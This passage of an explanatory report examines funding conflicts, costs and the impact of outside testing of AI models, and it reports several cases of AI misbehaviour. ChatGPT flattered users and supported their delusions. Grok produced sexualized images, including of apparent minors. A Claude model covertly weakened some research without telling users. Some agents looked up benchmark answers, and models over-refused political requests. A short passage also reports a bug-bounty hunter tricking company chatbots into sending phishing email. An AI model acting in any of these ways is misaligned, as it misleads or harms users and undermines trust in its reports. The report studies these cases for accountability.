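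Before S&P switched, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterward the difference disappeared, because S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The increase saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. General changes in the bond market can't easily explain the increase, since they would have affected Moody's ratings too.

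However, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the agencies began charging issuers, they predicted defaults more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies that investors paid. The paper attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. Both findings could be true, since an agency can learn more from a client and still favor it slightly.

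Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but argues that stopping issuers from paying for ratings wouldn't by itself make the ratings more accurate. That fits the Gujarat experiment, which changed who paid the auditors and also gave them a reason to report accurately.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

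The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation is over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished math problems that Epoch AI created with money from OpenAI. The public learned about the arrangement in stages.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announced the benchmark without naming OpenAI, whose permission it needed and had requested |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent; Epoch disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems |
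| January 2025 | After a contractor complained publicly, Epoch explained OpenAI's ownership and access, and apologized |
| April 2025 | Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 percent |
| June 2026 | Epoch published a corrected benchmark, having found errors in 42 percent of the problems |

The contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described contributors who thought only Epoch would run the benchmark and that the questions and answers would stay private. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that more than 60 mathematicians had not been told about the funding.

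OpenAI owned all 300 of the original problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a still unfinished set of 50 problems for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. The contract had prevented Epoch from telling the public about the funding sooner, as Fortune (2025) reported, but by Epoch's own account the contract had always let it tell contributors that an AI company was paying.

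The secrecy gave people good reason to distrust o3's score. OpenAI had only a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on the problems, though the company denied using them to guide o3's development. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, told critics that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

When Epoch tested the released o3 in April, the model scored much lower than OpenAI's headline number. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, although it seemed to confirm critics' fears. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* gives innocent explanations. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power and better supporting tools, or a different selection of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, confirmed that the public version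 was a different model. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that was close to Epoch's. Customers could still fairly complain that the headline number didn't describe the product they could buy.

The 50 problems with secret solutions are a useful but weak check, because modest cheating would be hard to detect. If a model scores 25 percent on the 250 problems that OpenAI holds in full, its score on the other 50 could differ by up to about 13 percentage points by chance alone.

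The most serious fault demonstrated in FrontierMath had no obvious connection to its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all models' scores rose while their rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores were wrong, but the errors don't seem to have favored OpenAI. Epoch AI's list of funders also includes OpenAI as a client for a 2026 FrontierMath data audit, so OpenAI may have helped pay for the corrections.

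Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now displays a notice about OpenAI's funding beside the FrontierMath benchmark. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice with its chart, so readers can see it without visiting Epoch's site.

### Comparisons between developers and outsiders

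FrontierMath is a single case. Broader comparisons in AI mostly concern who ran a test, which is related to who paid for it but isn't the same thing.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2024 research finding that models often scored substantially lower in outside evaluations than their developers had reported. Developers frequently used nonstandard prompts, so some of the gap may be exaggeration, and some may come from developers knowing how to get the best results from their own models.

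*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) checked 186 reports by AI developers for coverage of seven kinds of social impact. Each kind was missing from at least half of the reports, and the most neglected was missing from 92 percent. Developers may be avoiding awkward subjects, or they may not think such subjects belong in a technical report. Coverage differed little by type of organization, with reports covering an average of 1.57 kinds in academia, 1.46 in industry and 1.40 at nonprofits. These averages are mild evidence against the idea that nonprofit money produces broader testing, but they don't measure how harsh or accurate the reports were.

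### How far the older evidence applies

An evaluator that works for a fee is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors, because the company it evaluates chooses it, pays it and can decline to hire it again. Fabricated results seem less likely, though, because there are few AI evaluators and researchers study their public reports closely, so a fabricated result could end an organization. Gujarat had dozens of little-known audit firms, and the regulator barely read their reports.

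Bond ratings are probably a better guide to the size of the problem. S&P also had a reputation to protect, and its ratings still rose by a fifth of a category. A similar shift at an AI evaluator might affect how seriously it rated a failure or which result it put in the summary. That would be harder to catch than a false pollution reading, because two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model's behavior is dangerous.

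Donors to journalism usually aren't the subject of the stories they fund, so the evidence on advertising applies to them only loosely. A car manufacturer can cancel next month's advertisements after a bad story, while a foundation that gives through an intermediary can't respond as quickly. The recall study is still relevant because it concerns missing coverage, and the Washington Examiner's complaint about Tarbell's fellows was also mostly about their choice of subjects.

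Volunteers have no payer to please, but their findings can still be wrong. *Consumer Reports* takes no advertising, yet the US stock funds it recommended during the years Reuter and Zitzewitz studied earned 0.13 percentage points a month less than similar funds, though the gap was not statistically significant after adjusting for risk. Free credits and early access can also sway volunteers, and wanting to attract readers gives them a reason to make their findings sound alarming.

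### What disclosure and firewalls have achieved

Disclosing who paid for an opinion works best when readers can compare it with another one. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that investors demanded higher interest on a bond when the rating paid for by its issuer was better than one paid for by investors. They knew which agency had the conflict of interest and could see how far its rating differed from the other. Someone reading the only safety test of a new chatbot can't make that adjustment because there is no second result to compare it with.

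Professional investors also have far more practice than ordinary readers. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. A laboratory game with small payments is very different from an AI evaluation, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest corrects for it.

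Firewalls also have a mixed record. In Gujarat, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licenses for false reports, yet 29 percent of readings were falsely reported as legal. *Wine Spectator* says its critics taste wines blind, but Reuter found that its advertisers got slightly higher ratings than other winemakers, using the ratings of a magazine without advertising as the benchmark. About half of the difference came from *Wine Spectator*'s selective retasting of advertisers' wines. The blind tasting may have worked as intended while someone outside it chose which wines to retaste.

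The two newspapers in the mutual fund study are the best evidence for a firewall, because their recommendations didn't favor advertisers. But they also earned little from mutual fund advertising, so the study can't show whether their rules or their other income prevented bias.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends both remedies for private AI evaluators: a "Financial Incentive Statement" and internal walls like those in banks. Its main concern is companies that sell a developer training data and also evaluate its models, since they have a reason to design tests that suit their client. Arena's overlap with the market for training feedback raises a similar concern. The paper's proposals are sensible and inexpensive, but it doesn't test whether they would change any results.

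### A study that could settle the question

Comparing company-funded evaluations with independent ones wouldn't be enough to show that money changes the findings. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper about research on language technology, cites an example from nutrition, where studies funded entirely by industry were seven times more likely to reach favorable conclusions than studies with no industry money. The money may have changed those conclusions, but companies may also have chosen to fund studies that were likely to go their way.

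Researchers could avoid this problem by adapting the Gujarat experiment and testing its parts separately. They would commission 280 assessments, each of one claim about one model, such as that a chatbot gives safe advice about common medicines. For each, they would decide three things at random:

- whether the developer or a neutral fund pays;
- whether the developer or the researchers choose the evaluator;
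- whether the evaluator expects someone to repeat the test.

Every evaluator would get the same fee, access and time. A second team that didn't know the conditions would then repeat every assessment on the same version of the model. The main measure would be how often the original evaluators approved a claim that the second team found to be false.

Each of the three comparisons would have 140 assessments on each side. If one condition raised the rate of false approvals from 5 to 15 percent, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. About 40 assessments on each side would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Gujarat. At $5,000 per assessment, carrying out all 280 twice would cost $2.8 million. The study would need to be somewhat larger if the same evaluators did many of the assessments, and several times larger to test whether the conditions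 work only in combination.

The main obstacle is that developers would have to take part, and those with the most to hide would be the least willing. A legislature that already required audits could also require developers to participate. Without such a law, researchers could test open-weight models and persuade their developers to pay half of the fees.

In a similar study of reporters, a fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose among them at random. Readers who didn't know who had been selected could then compare the subjects and tone of both groups' later articles. Tarbell accepts few fellows each year, so the study would have to run for several years or include several programs.

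Hobbyists would be the easiest to study. A neutral fund could offer several hundred of them $500 each in credits to test a particular model. The model's maker would pay for a randomly chosen half, and those hobbyists would be told. If they found fewer faults than the others, free credits would need the same scrutiny as cash payments.

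## Whether outsiders can still afford to test and report

Free credits matter more than they used to, because a serious test of a current model can cost more than most people would spend on a hobby. Most of the increase in cost comes from testing agents. A chatbot usually answers a question in one step, but an agent may take a hundred steps to finish a task. At each step, the software that connects the agent to its tools (the scaffold) sends the model most of what has happened so far. The tester pays for that text every time, though at a discount if the company has stored it.

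### The bill for testing agents

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of testing costs. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses a later copy of the leaderboard's data and reports that testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks cost a median of about $800. A single evaluation on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, could cost as much as $2,829.

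Paying more didn't reliably produce better results. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on the leaderboard's web-browsing test. One cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while the other cost $171 and completed 42 percent. A tester can't know in advance which combination of model and scaffold will waste money. Mistakes are expensive too. Kapoor and colleagues had spent a significant amount before they found that test data had leaked into one of their customer-service agents and had to throw out its results.

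Agents are inconsistent, so testers need to run each test several times, which raises the cost. Hugging Face cites a customer-service test in which success fell from 60 percent on a single try to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed on all eight tries. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Its organizers had planned to maintain it and add new models for two years, but by April 2026 they had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

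Repeating a test is a costly way to make an average score more precise. For n tasks with k runs each, the variance of the score is:

B/n + W/(nk)

B measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and W measures the luck from one run to the next. Suppose an agent averages 50 percent on 200 tasks, and B and W are both 0.125. One run per task gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and five runs per task give 2.7. A tester who pays five times as much removes less than a quarter of the error. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.6 points for the same money, but somebody would have to write 800 more tasks. Repeating tasks is still the only way to learn whether an agent is dependable, which is often what its users most need to know.

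Testing costs have risen since 2025. Late that year, running a leading model through the main index of Artificial Analysis, which sells model comparisons, cost between $859 and $1,498, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Published figures for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, range from $6,228 to $9,940. The higher figure is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

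Harder tests explain part of the rise in cost, because Artificial Analysis replaces questions that most models can answer. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the cost of testing OpenAI's new model at $3.26 per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives $6.24 for the same model on the current version of the index, at the same token prices. At its highest effort setting, the model spends an average of 19 minutes on each task.

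Testing models on office work costs even more. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model averaged $17.79, 36 minutes and 103 turns per task at its highest setting on a private benchmark. The benchmark's tasks involve thousands of files and end in a report, presentation or spreadsheet.

Testers also have trouble knowing when to stop spending. Evaluators commonly let an agent use more tokens until its score levels off (METR, 2026). In March, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results suggesting that tests with modest computing limits understate what agents can do in cybersecurity. A hobbyist who caps each run at $2 and finds no dangerous skill may have stopped too early to see one.

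Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 75 days later. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day.

### Cheaper models and smaller tests

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that performance close to the best available had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. But the newest models often use more tokens, which can cancel a price cut. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20 percent more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75 percent. Falling prices therefore help people who want to test each new flagship model less than they help people who study abilities that older models already had.

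Open-weight models are far cheaper. Willison highlighted a chart that put DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 3 cents per task, while the higher-scoring models cost between 40 cents and $3. A thousand DeepSeek runs would cost about $28. Smaller models need no API. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a laptop with an Nvidia chip, running a version of Alibaba's Qwen, had completed the firm's local agent workload in under 19 minutes.

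Some closed models are also free to test without credits from the companies. Google offers a free tier to anyone, but one listed benefit of its paid tier is that Google doesn't use customers' content to improve its products. It may therefore use free users' test questions for that purpose.

Testers can also use fewer tasks. For older question-and-answer benchmarks, Hugging Face cites a method that estimated scores on a 14,000-question test from 100 questions, with an error of about 2 percent. The reductions are smaller for agent tests. Using only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents passed cuts the cost by a factor of two to three and a half and keeps the ranking of agents roughly the same. Both methods depend on someone else having paid for the earlier runs and published the details. Hugging Face wants evaluators to share their full logs in a common format. It has an interest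 in this because it hosts a repository for such logs, but sharing would save small testers a lot of money.

### A hobbyist's budget

Suppose a hobbyist has written 200 agent tasks and wants to run each five times on three current models. That is 1,000 runs per model, about as many as a professional evaluator would do. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* describes 322 tasks with three attempts at each, or 966 runs.

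This estimate assumes that each run reads a million tokens, 90% of them at the discount for stored text, and writes 30,000. Artificial Analysis recorded a similar mix for GPT-6 Astra, which read about 31 tokens for each one it wrote. The prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Cost | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
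|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 new input tokens | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.30 |
| 900,000 stored input tokens | $0.36 | $0.18 | $0.135 |
| 30,000 output tokens | $1.20 | $1.20 | $0.45 |
| One run | $2.36 | $2.18 | $0.885 |
| 1,000 runs | $2,360 | $2,180 | $885 |

The whole test costs $5,425, not counting web searches, storage charges or a botched first attempt. A hobbyist who didn't know how to use the discount for stored text would pay $21,850.

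The total depends heavily on task length. GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per index task at its lowest effort and $6.24 at its highest, so this budget covers only fairly modest runs. If all three models cost as much per task as Claude Opus 5 did on office work, the total would be about $53,000.

OpenAI takes 40 percent off requests that can wait up to eight hours, but this discount is less useful for testing agents. An agent needs each answer before it can take the next step, so a run with 100 steps could take more than a month if each one waited the full eight hours. Many people instead use coding agents through a flat monthly plan, which may be much cheaper, though usage limits would make 1,000 runs slow.

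OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. At that rate, the hobbyist's entire $5,425 experiment would be a little over two days' use. Fortune (2026) reported that the median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months, and few outsiders' budgets can have grown that fast.

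A $10,000 reporting grant would pay for the test once and leave $4,575. Repeating it for every new generation of models, about five times a year at the recent pace, would cost about $27,000 annually, more than the largest reporting grant Tarbell used to make.

A hobbyist's time may be worth more than the tokens. If each task takes an hour to write and check, 200 tasks take five weeks of full-time work, worth $10,000 at $50 an hour. Models can draft tasks, but someone has to check them, as the errors in FrontierMath show. Testers should also check how agents got their scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their agents' logs and found problems that the scores alone would not have revealed. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, and others had charged flights to the wrong credit card.

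Outside testers also face limits unrelated to price. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data-retention rules. Fable 5.2 still routes many questions about biology and hacking to weaker models.

### Fewer jobs on technology desks

A newsroom can afford this test more easily, since $5,425 is less than three weeks' pay for a reporter who earns $100,000. Keeping the reporter on staff is harder. Business Insider laid off 21 percent of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, said the company had to withstand "extreme traffic drops outside of our control". Yahoo had sold TechCrunch, a well-known technology news site, to the investment firm Regent two months earlier. In February 2026 the *Washington Post* laid off about a third of its employees, including the reporter who covered Amazon,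 the company founded by the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos.

Publishers often blame AI summaries, the answers that Google began showing above its search results in the United States in May 2024. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of searches without a summary and 8 percent of searches with one. Google disputed the study's methods. The study was also observational, and summaries appear more often when people search for questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway.

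Pew found summaries in about 18 percent of searches. If its figures are accurate and those searches would otherwise have had a 15 percent click rate, the summaries reduced all clicks by roughly 8 percent at the time. Publishers saw a similar fall soon afterward. Their trade body, Digital Content Next, reported that visits from Google to 19 members fell by a median of 10 percent in May and June 2025, compared with a year earlier.

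Later figures from Chartbeat, which measures publishers' traffic, show a worse decline. Google searches sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year before, and 38 percent fewer in the United States. By then Google was showing more summaries, and some people had started asking chatbots instead of searching. But the United States held a presidential election in November 2024, so part of the fall would have happened anyway.

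Much of the damage predates Google's AI summaries. The *Post*'s executive editor, Matt Murray, told staff that its search traffic had fallen by nearly half in three years, starting more than a year before the summaries appeared. The paper also lost more than 250,000 subscribers in late 2024, according to NPR, after Bezos stopped it from endorsing a presidential candidate. Pew found that American newsroom employment fell by 26 percent between 2008 and 2020. Facebook sent news sites about half as many visitors at the end of 2023 as at the start of that year.

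Outlets that test products were also struggling before AI summaries arrived. Red Ventures bought the review site CNET for $500 million in 2020 and sold it for a little over $100 million in August 2024, only three months after the summaries launched. AnandTech, which had published unusually thorough hardware tests for 27 years, closed the same month. AI summaries have further weakened the business, but removing them wouldn't bring those jobs back.

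Publications with paying readers have done better. The *New York Times* added about 1.4 million digital subscribers in 2025, though many of them also wanted its games and recipes. *Wired* gained more than 60,000 subscribers in February 2025, by its own account, while it was reporting on Elon Musk's cuts to the federal government. 404 Media's founders also built a successful subscription business with a staff of four. Their success shows that readers will pay for aggressive technology reporting, but it is weaker evidence that they will pay for systematic tests of AI models, which made up little of what these publications sold.

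### Testers who stop, and testers who get hired

Nobody counts how many people stop updating their AI benchmarks. The closest figures come from open-source software, where volunteers also maintain things that companies use. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, 60 percent of maintainers were unpaid, and about as many had quit or considered quitting. AI testers have another reason to quit, because each new model makes their last result less interesting.

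Well-supported projects also close. Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after evaluating more than 13,000 models, because it thought the tests were losing their relevance. That was better than leaving an obsolete ranking online. The closure of Papers with Code that July was more troubling. Volunteers had helped build this free public record of which models scored best on thousands of benchmarks, but Meta, which makes AI models itself, had owned it since 2019 and could therefore shut it down.

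Other projects lose their founders to AI companies. Aidan McLaughlin created AidanBench, which counts how many different sensible answers a model can give to an open-ended question, and later joined OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it ranked. Such moves can improve the companies' products, because a skilled tester can find faults before release. But the public loses an independent tester, and those who remain know that a possible future employer is reading their work. A neutral fund could make it easier for testers to stay independent by paying for upkeep as well as new projects. Even $20,000 a year might persuade someone to maintain a useful test, though it couldn't compete with a salary at a leading AI company.

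### What one person can still do

Outsiders can still do plenty of useful testing and reporting cheaply. A reporter can interview former employees, compare a system card with the product, or try the same dangerous question on several chatbots for the price of a few subscriptions. Conversation tests are inexpensive even through an API. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports a cost of $37.13 for one test of models in multi-turn conversations.

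Asking each of the three models in the hobbyist's budget 500 medical questions, five times each, would cost about $485. That assumes 200 tokens per question and 2,000 per answer, including the model's reasoning. At the other extreme, *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) used more than 28,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to test AI agents that control simulated robots.

| Kind of test | Approximate cost | Can one person afford it? |
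|---|---|---|
| Trying a chatbot by hand | Free, or a monthly subscription | Yes |
| 500 medical questions, five times on three models | $485 | Yes |
| 200 short agent tasks, five times on three models | $5,425 | Once, with savings or a grant |
| The same number of long office tasks | $53,000 | No |
| The robot study | More than $120,000 in API fees, plus the processors | No |
| Everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, eight times | $320,000 at 2025 prices | No |

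Finding a failure is also much cheaper than showing that failures are rare. One reproducible conversation in which a chatbot recommends a fatal dose is enough for a story. A tester needs about 3,000 consecutive tries without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries. With GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost about $245 for medical questions and $7,080 for the short agent tasks, and each result would apply only to that version of the model and that kind of task.

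## Whether outside scrutiny changes what companies do

A $485 test of medical answers is well worth the money if it gets a company to correct a dangerous answer. It is worth much less if the company ignores the result or would have made the correction anyway. There were examples of each in 2025 and 2026.

### Flattery from ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, a fault that took a few minutes of ordinary use to find. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the updated model also supported delusions and destructive ideas, and AI experts and former executives joined the complaints.

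OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's quick response to an update that made its model sycophantic, meaning excessively flattering and agreeable. By Sunday, three days after the release began, OpenAI had enough evidence to change the model's hidden instructions. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later. The company also admitted that some of its own expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked the update. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

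OpenAI was monitoring usage itself, so it might have reversed the update without a public outcry, though perhaps more slowly. Criticism may also have improved its explanation. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed on 2 May. In it, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat faults in a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

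The rollback didn't end the wider problem. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* cites a later *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found dozens of chats in which ChatGPT made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. The *New York Times* analyzed 300 hours of conversation with one man who briefly thought he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. Some of these chats may predate the rollback. Documenting them took far more work than noticing the flattery.

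### Meta's rules on children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters relied on a copy of the document rather than on testing the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, along with its chief ethicist, according to *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the Reuters story as carried by Dawn.

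Meta removed the passages on flirting with children after Reuters asked about them in August, before the story came out on the 14th. The *Journal* had already reported that the chatbots flirted with teenagers, but Meta kept the passages after that story. Meta probably acted this time because the document meant it could no longer blame the chatbots for breaking its rules.

Meta left other passages that Reuters had raised unchanged and declined to provide the revised document, so outsiders couldn't check the changes. The next day Hawley (2025), a US senator, told Meta to preserve its records and produce documents for Congress. Two weeks later Meta told TechCrunch that it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

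### Sexualized images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images for AI Forensics, a research group funded by foundations. Of these, 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, and 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

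AI Forensics published that count on 5 January. Three days later X limited image generation to paying users, and the following week it blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that in a second count, on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent. But further testing found gaps that X's announcement alone would not have revealed. Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity, and on 19 January the group was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors.

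xAI could hardly have been unaware of the problem. Musk had posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, victims were complaining on X, and several governments had opened investigations. Those governments could punish X, so they may have influenced it more than any count did.

The most widely quoted figures came too late to cause the restrictions. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported two estimates on 22 January. The *New York Times* used AI models to sort 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued over earlier research, put the total at about 3 million.

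Much of the gap comes from definitions, because the center also counted men and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in the center's sample were sexualized. In a random sample that size, chance would move the share by less than one percentage point. The center's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it is based on only 101 examples. Even if the center labeled every image correctly, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

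### Two complaints about Claude

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it included a safeguard that would make the model less effective at some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard itself and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog the next day and thought it was the first time Anthropic had announced interventions of this kind. The same day, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company had backed down after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

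This scrutiny cost little, since it took only careful reading and a blog. It also depended on Anthropic disclosing the limit, because a tester who hadn't known about it would have had trouble distinguishing it from an ordinary weakness in the model.

Anthropic had been slower to accept a complaint that spring. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described customers swapping anecdotes, prompts and benchmarks to work out why Claude seemed to have got worse. One of them, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported speculation about the company's motives and whether it could serve all its new customers.

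Anthropic at first denied that it was weakening Claude to cope with demand. *Mystery solved* reports that the company later concluded that changes to the software and instructions around the model had probably caused the decline. In *Has Your AI Model Gotten Stupider?*, Neela summarizes the company's account of three such changes. One was on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. Complaints were still spreading six weeks later.

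The customers were right that Claude had got worse, but those who thought Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model were wrong. They could not check, because they saw only the finished product. Anthropic knew it had changed the setting, but apparently took weeks to connect the change with the complaints.

### Security flaws

Companies handle conventional security flaws in a more orderly way. On 18 October 2026, researchers told OpenAI that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could let an attacker read the user's private chats, and nothing suggests that the company already knew. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the problem three days later, fixed it on 26 October and paid $5,000. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) adds that OpenAI rated the flaw P1 for priority.

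The previous month, OpenAI had acknowledged fixing a flaw that the Objective-See Foundation found in ChatGPT's Mac app. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Expose Chat Logs, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that malware already on the computer could have exploited it with about a dozen lines of code.

Outside testing can pay well even without expensive equipment. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends by tricking companies' customer-service chatbots. In one case, he got a chatbot to send a phishing email from the company's address.

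Some security reports still produce little change. In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security said that many of the dozens of flaws it had reported privately were still unfixed. They affected software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, notes that fixes existed for five flaws the firm had identified publicly. Publicity may not have prompted those fixes, because security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

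### A study with no visible response

Companies have less reason to fix bias quickly. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Meta-funded Oversight Board, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each model was asked for content such as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about a country's leader. The models refused 34 percent of requests about places that punish political criticism, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and 14 percent of requests about five places that don't, including Japan and Chile.

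The whole study involved up to 14,000 queries. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens at $15 per million, the models' output cost about $210. Paying people to design the test and check the results would have cost much more.

The Board ran the queries in March and published in July. The Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond but got no immediate replies, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. A month later, OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) described such refusals as a current problem. A company may have made changes quietly, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they were already aware of the pattern.

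This finding was easier to ignore than the Grok images, because nobody could identify a victim or a single setting to switch off. The Board couldn't determine whether the refusals came from training data, safety training or deliberate rules, and it declined to draw firm conclusions about any one model. Companies could also use the delay as an excuse, since one of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.1, was almost a year old by July, and Anthropic had since launched Fable 5.

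### How mistakes get caught

Reporters can also misdescribe a sound test. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened with a description of how "Anthropic's chatbot" would answer readers. But the Board had tested the underlying models through cloud services, with the services' extra safety filters turned off, and had warned that this didn't simulate chatbot apps. Anyone could catch the mistake because the Board had published its methods.

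The Board also checked the software it used to decide which answers counted as refusals. Two people each labeled the same 390 answers without seeing the software's decisions or each other's labels. The software matched the agreed human labels 97 percent of the time.

In a well-known error from 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent to 2.4 percent in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version nearly always answered yes and the newer one nearly always answered no, so the test had measured a change in the model's default answer rather than in its ability. Narayanan and Kapoor could see this because the researchers had shared their data. A revised test that included non-prime numbers showed a smaller fall, from 84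 to 51 percent.

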